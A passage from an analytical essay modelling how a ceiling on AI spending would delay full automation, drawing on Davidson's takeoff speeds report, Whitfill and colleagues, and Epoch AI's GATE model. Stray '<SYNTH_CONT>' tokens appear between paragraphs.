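The ceiling matters less if investors wake up to AI late. A late wake-up delays AI, but it also keeps spending low, so the ramp rate limits progress for longer. Spending is more likely to hit the ceiling if investors wake up early and the remaining technical problems turn out to be hard. The world is closer to that situation than Davidson expected, because investment in AI has grown so much since he wrote.

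### If AI improves its own software

A ceiling on spending limits the number of chips, but better algorithms can run on existing chips. If AI speeds up software research enough, growth in spending accounts for only a small part of total progress.

Davidson's simulations show how quickly this could happen. He reports doubling times for software, hardware efficiency and GWP at various points before full automation. The next table converts his medians to continuous growth rates and adds them to get the growth of effective compute when spending is a constant share of GWP. At a ramp rate of 22%, the ceiling removes another 19 percentage points of growth. The last column gives this loss as a share of total growth without the ceiling.

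| Years before full automation | Growth at a constant share of GWP | Share of growth lost to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 23% |
| 2 | 144% | 12% |
| 1 | 677% | 3% |

Adding medians from different simulations gives only a rough estimate, but the pattern is clear. If spending reaches its ceiling in the last year or two, the delay is weeks or months. If spending reaches it much earlier, the ceiling also postpones when AI starts to accelerate research, and the delay can be several years.

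The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates, using a simplified version of its model, that AI contributes more than growth in human research to both software and hardware progress once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. AI has a comparable effect on spending at about 45%, because a large part of the economy's output comes from machinery and buildings. Software would therefore benefit first. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if the tasks AI couldn't do held up the others.

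A ceiling would raise the threshold for software, which is the share of tasks AI must automate before it contributes more than people to the growth of research. In this version, AI's contribution is the share of tasks it has automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. Human research grows by 25% a year, so the threshold is 31% of tasks if effective compute grows by 81%, and 40% if it grows by 62%.

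### Could software progress continue with no new chips?

Once AI can do all software research, progress might accelerate even if the number of chips stays fixed. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, whether this happens depends on a parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double the total amount of research ever done. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is exactly 1, software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000 AI researchers and the next doubling also takes a year. If r is greater than 1, the chips can run more than 2,000 and the next doubling takes less than a year. Progress then keeps accelerating until r falls or something other than research labour runs short.

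Davidson's best guess for r is 1.25, within a range of 0.8 to 5. Image recognition data suggested about 2.5, but he halved it because researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and might be less efficient at something nobody has done before.

Even if r is below 1, the sudden arrival of many AI researchers could produce rapid progress for a while. In one of Davidson's examples, software efficiency doubles four times, with the doublings taking 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks. Software becomes 16 times more efficient in 30 weeks, a larger gain than a tenfold higher spending ceiling would provide.

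The number of chips would still affect the pace. Davidson imagines 100 million AI researchers at a time when doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years. They would finish the doubling in about two weeks, though he rounds this up to a month. With a tenth as many chips to run them, the same doubling would take about five months.

### If software research needs large experiments

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a spending ceiling would slow software progress as well as reduce the compute available for training.

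Davidson's report examines how serious this could be. Each time software doubles in efficiency, an experiment of a given kind needs half as much compute. If the next doubling takes twice as many experiments, the total compute needed stays the same and a fixed stock of chips is enough. If it takes more than twice as many, researchers eventually run short. They are more likely to run short if they are also making AI more capable, because experiments on more capable models may need more compute.

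Researchers could respond by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early or relying more on theory. Davidson still lowers his probability that software progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips from about 85% to about 70%.

His other worry is that researchers may have found many better algorithms only because they had more compute to run them with. A comparison of two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, gave mixed evidence. With a small amount of compute, Stockfish matched Fritz using about 100 times less. With 100 times more compute, it needed about 500 times less, which suggests the newer algorithms depended partly on larger computers. But Stockfish's lead in chess rating fell from about 1,000 points with the small amount to about 800 with the large one, which is evidence against that dependence.

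After considering both problems, Davidson puts the probability at about 65% and expects the acceleration to last for two to three orders of magnitude instead of five. That would still have the same effect as raising the spending ceiling 100-fold to 1,000-fold, which is impossible when compute already takes 1% of GWP.

Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic because software progress in their main model eventually slows in proportion to experimental compute. In the earlier example with two OOMs left, growth in physical compute falls from 50% to 31% a year at the ceiling. If software progress slows by the same proportion, it falls from 31% to 19%.

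| Assumption about software | Spending still growing | Spending at its ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves by 31% a year regardless | 5.7 years | 7.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 5.7 years | 9.2 years | 3.5 years |
| AI raises progress to 110% a year | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 0.4 years |

The delay is about nine times longer if software progress depends on experiments than if AI keeps improving software quickly. In reality, the slowdown from experiments would take time to appear, so a delay of 3.5 years is probably too long for that case.

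### Steeper adjustment costs in *GATE*

Epoch AI's *GATE* has no fixed ceiling, so the closest equivalent to changing one is to make rapid expansion more expensive or investment less attractive. Potlogea and Ho made investment less attractive with the model's R&D wedge and investor uncertainty. They also used an option that keeps workers who lose tasks to AI from moving to other tasks. With all three, GWP still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation.

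In *GATE*, explosive growth still occurs when the wedge and uncertainty reduce early AI investment by more than a third. But the reduced investment is still about 15% of gross world product, far above current spending, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a 1% ceiling. *GATE* also leaves out the main way around a ceiling, which is rapid software progress without extreme economic growth. Potlogea and Ho note that software in the model can become several orders of magnitude more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000%.

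*GATE* doesn't report a run with steeper adjustment costs, but its equation gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the world spends a constant share of output on AI hardware, GWP grows by 3% a year, and hardware efficiency improves by 27.5%. Once the stock of compute is growing steadily, the same budget supports 45% less compute if the exponent on adjustment costs is 5, the top of Epoch AI's range, instead of the default of 4. It supports 76% more than the default if the exponent is 3, the bottom of the range. If effective compute is growing by 62% a year, either change moves the date of full automation by about one year.

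Adjustment costs also delay the benefit of a higher ceiling. With the default exponent, a tenfold larger budget eventually supports ten times as much compute. But in its first year it buys only 2.4 times as much new compute as the smaller budget would, and leaves the total stock about 65% larger. That equals less than ten months of progress, compared with the 3.7 years that a tenfold higher ceiling could eventually save. *GATE*'s planner might respond to steeper costs by investing earlier or investing less, so a full simulation could give a shorter or longer delay.
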